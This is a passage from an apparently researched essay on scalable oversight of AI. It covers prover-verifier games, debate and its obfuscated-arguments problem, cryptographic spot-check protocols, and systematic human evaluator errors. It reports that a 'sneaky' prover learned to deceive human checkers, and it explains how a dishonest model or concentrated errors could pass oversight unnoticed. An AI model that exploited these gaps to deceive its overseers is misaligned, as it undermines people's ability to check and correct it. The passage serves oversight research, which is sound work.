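However, the method also requires the developer to know what she believed and which features each program really has. Nobody can fill in the second program's row of the table without knowing that the program is flawed. Getting ARC's reporter to describe what has happened to the diamond is a similar problem. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations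 of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

A simpler idea is to ask evaluators how sure they are and give more weight to confident feedback. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this weighting among its open research problems. It could reduce the effect of judgments that evaluators doubt, but the woman who missed the flaw in the second program had no doubts. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, can also mislead people without their noticing. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that biases in human evaluators can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

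### Answers that are easier to check

Another approach is to train the policy to write answers that a weak judge can follow. In a prover-verifier game, a small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while a stronger model, the prover, learns to write solutions for it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024) used school mathematics problems and gave the prover two roles. In the helpful role, the prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier accepted. In the sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solutions.

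The effect carried over to people with limited time. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method made good work easier to check, but it also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. Because the method relied throughout on an answer key to determine which solutions were right, it can help an oracle who has too little time or attention, but not one whose answer key is wrong.

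A related approach replaces the learned verifier with a mathematical guarantee. Chen and colleagues describe self-proving models, which answer a question and then exchange messages with a verifier to prove that the answer is correct. This works only for computations that already have such a proof method, which excludes most questions of human judgment.

### Debate and the single disputed step

Debate is meant for work that is too long for the oracle to check in full. In one protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model A carries out a task and writes down every step. Model B looks for a mistake and names the step where it occurs. The verifier checks only that step, with the oracle's help if necessary, and B wins if the step is wrong.

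This version assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Since people don't, another version has A predict how often they will give each answer. Suppose the task is to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, the verifier asks a group of raters that one question, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

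Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore requires that changing the probability of each human answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgments is then proportional to $K^2$. If $K$ stays the same as tasks get longer, so does the number of judgments. For some tasks, however, $K$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, and debate saves no human effort. The constants are also so large that the published protocol needs millions of judgments even for $K=1$, so the theorem is mainly about how the number of judgments grows.

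Debate still depends on B finding the mistake. A dishonest model may be able to quickly write an argument that an honest opponent would need an impractically long time to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The guarantee avoids it by covering only work that people could have checked themselves by reading all of it.

Debate also depends on the oracle being right about the disputed step. Allowing for randomness in the oracle's answers doesn't remove this assumption, since most people may overlook the same flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions, either a random subset or an arbitrary one of limited size.

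### One model and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues do without the second model because debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which tells the truth. They rely instead on the task being robust. A computation that asks the oracle $\ell$ questions is $\varepsilon$-robust if, for every input, changing any set of up to $\varepsilon\ell$ answers leaves its output the same. If later questions depend on earlier answers, those questions are recalculated after each change.

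The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. The model carries out the whole computation and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of its list of questions and answers. It can't change the list afterwards without breaking the cryptography.
2. The model gives a cryptographic proof that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ places in the list at random, has the model reveal those entries, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

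Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the verifier makes 200 checks. If more than 1% of the listed answers differ from the oracle's, the probability that every check misses them is less than $0.99^{200}=0.134$. In general,

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx0.135$$

If no more than 1% of the answers differ, the checks may well miss them, but the output is still correct because the computation is robust. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 200 would be enough for a thousand questions or a million. With 500 checks, the probability of missing the errors would fall to about 0.7%.

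The checks compare the list with the oracle's answers, so they can't reveal the oracle's own mistakes. Robustness also provides some protection against these mistakes, because correcting them all wouldn't change the output if the oracle is wrong about no more than 1% of the questions.

Other computations depend on every answer. If the output is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, one changed answer reverses it, and 200 checks on a list of 10,000 would find that answer only 2% of the time. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol can avoid this problem for all computations. The proof concerns a random oracle, whose answers to different questions are unrelated. For some computations that take $t$ steps, no verifier can check the result with far fewer than $t$ queries, even if it exchanges many messages with the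 prover and the prover's computing power is limited. People do answer related questions in related ways, so the theorem doesn't rule out protocols that exploit such patterns.

The legal contract example described earlier isn't robust in its simplest form. If all 1,000 passages have to be correct, one changed answer can reject a good contract. Majority voting, the remedy that Chen and colleagues suggest, doesn't help much. If five people judge each passage, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the result. That is 0.06% of the answers, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.0006 and the verifier needs more than 3,300 checks, while an expert could check every passage once with 1,000. Asking more people about each passage doesn't solve this, because the total number of answers grows about as fast as the number needed to overturn a majority.

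Debate suits the contract better, since B only has to point to one bad passage. A more lenient rule, such as accepting the contract if at least 90% of its passages are correct, would tolerate many changed answers when 99% are correct. It would still fail the definition, because if exactly 90% were correct, a single changed answer could reverse the decision to accept the contract. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalize the benefits of redundancy and which real oversight tasks are robust. Their protocol also requires the verifier to have a description of the computation, so it doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

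### Errors in the answers that decide the outcome

A low overall error rate isn't enough if the errors fall on the most important questions. Suppose a safety review consists of 10,000 questions, and ten of them concern the one hazard that decides whether a system is safe. Changing the answers to these ten, only 0.1% of the total, would reverse the conclusion, so the review isn't 1%-robust. If a model answered all ten wrongly, 200 random checks would miss all ten 82% of the time. If the experts misjudged the hazard in the same way, even checking one of the ten wouldn't reveal the error.

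Training makes AI agents more likely to err where their human reviewers do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimization pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the ones that reviewers notice. The paper is mainly concerned with research tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. On such tasks, the agents' and reviewers' errors would tend to coincide.

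The debate safety case discussed earlier lists "good human input" as a premise. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) instead places the requirement on the whole procedure. It represents the human oracle as $H$, which gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, and the rest of the procedure as $M$, which includes when to consult people, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges. Developers need to show that $M(H)$ is safe, so people may make mistakes as long as the procedure compensates for them. $M$ can compensate for random errors by asking enough people. Systematic errors are harder because additional people would give the same wrong answer, so $M$ has to reach a safe result despite that answer.

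In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose the value of its parameter $\varepsilon$. A developer who wants to use spot checks faces a similar question, since the number of checks depends on how many wrong answers are acceptable for the task. Experts could estimate an overall error rate by re-examining a random sample of verdicts, but the sample would probably include none of the ten questions that decide the safety review.
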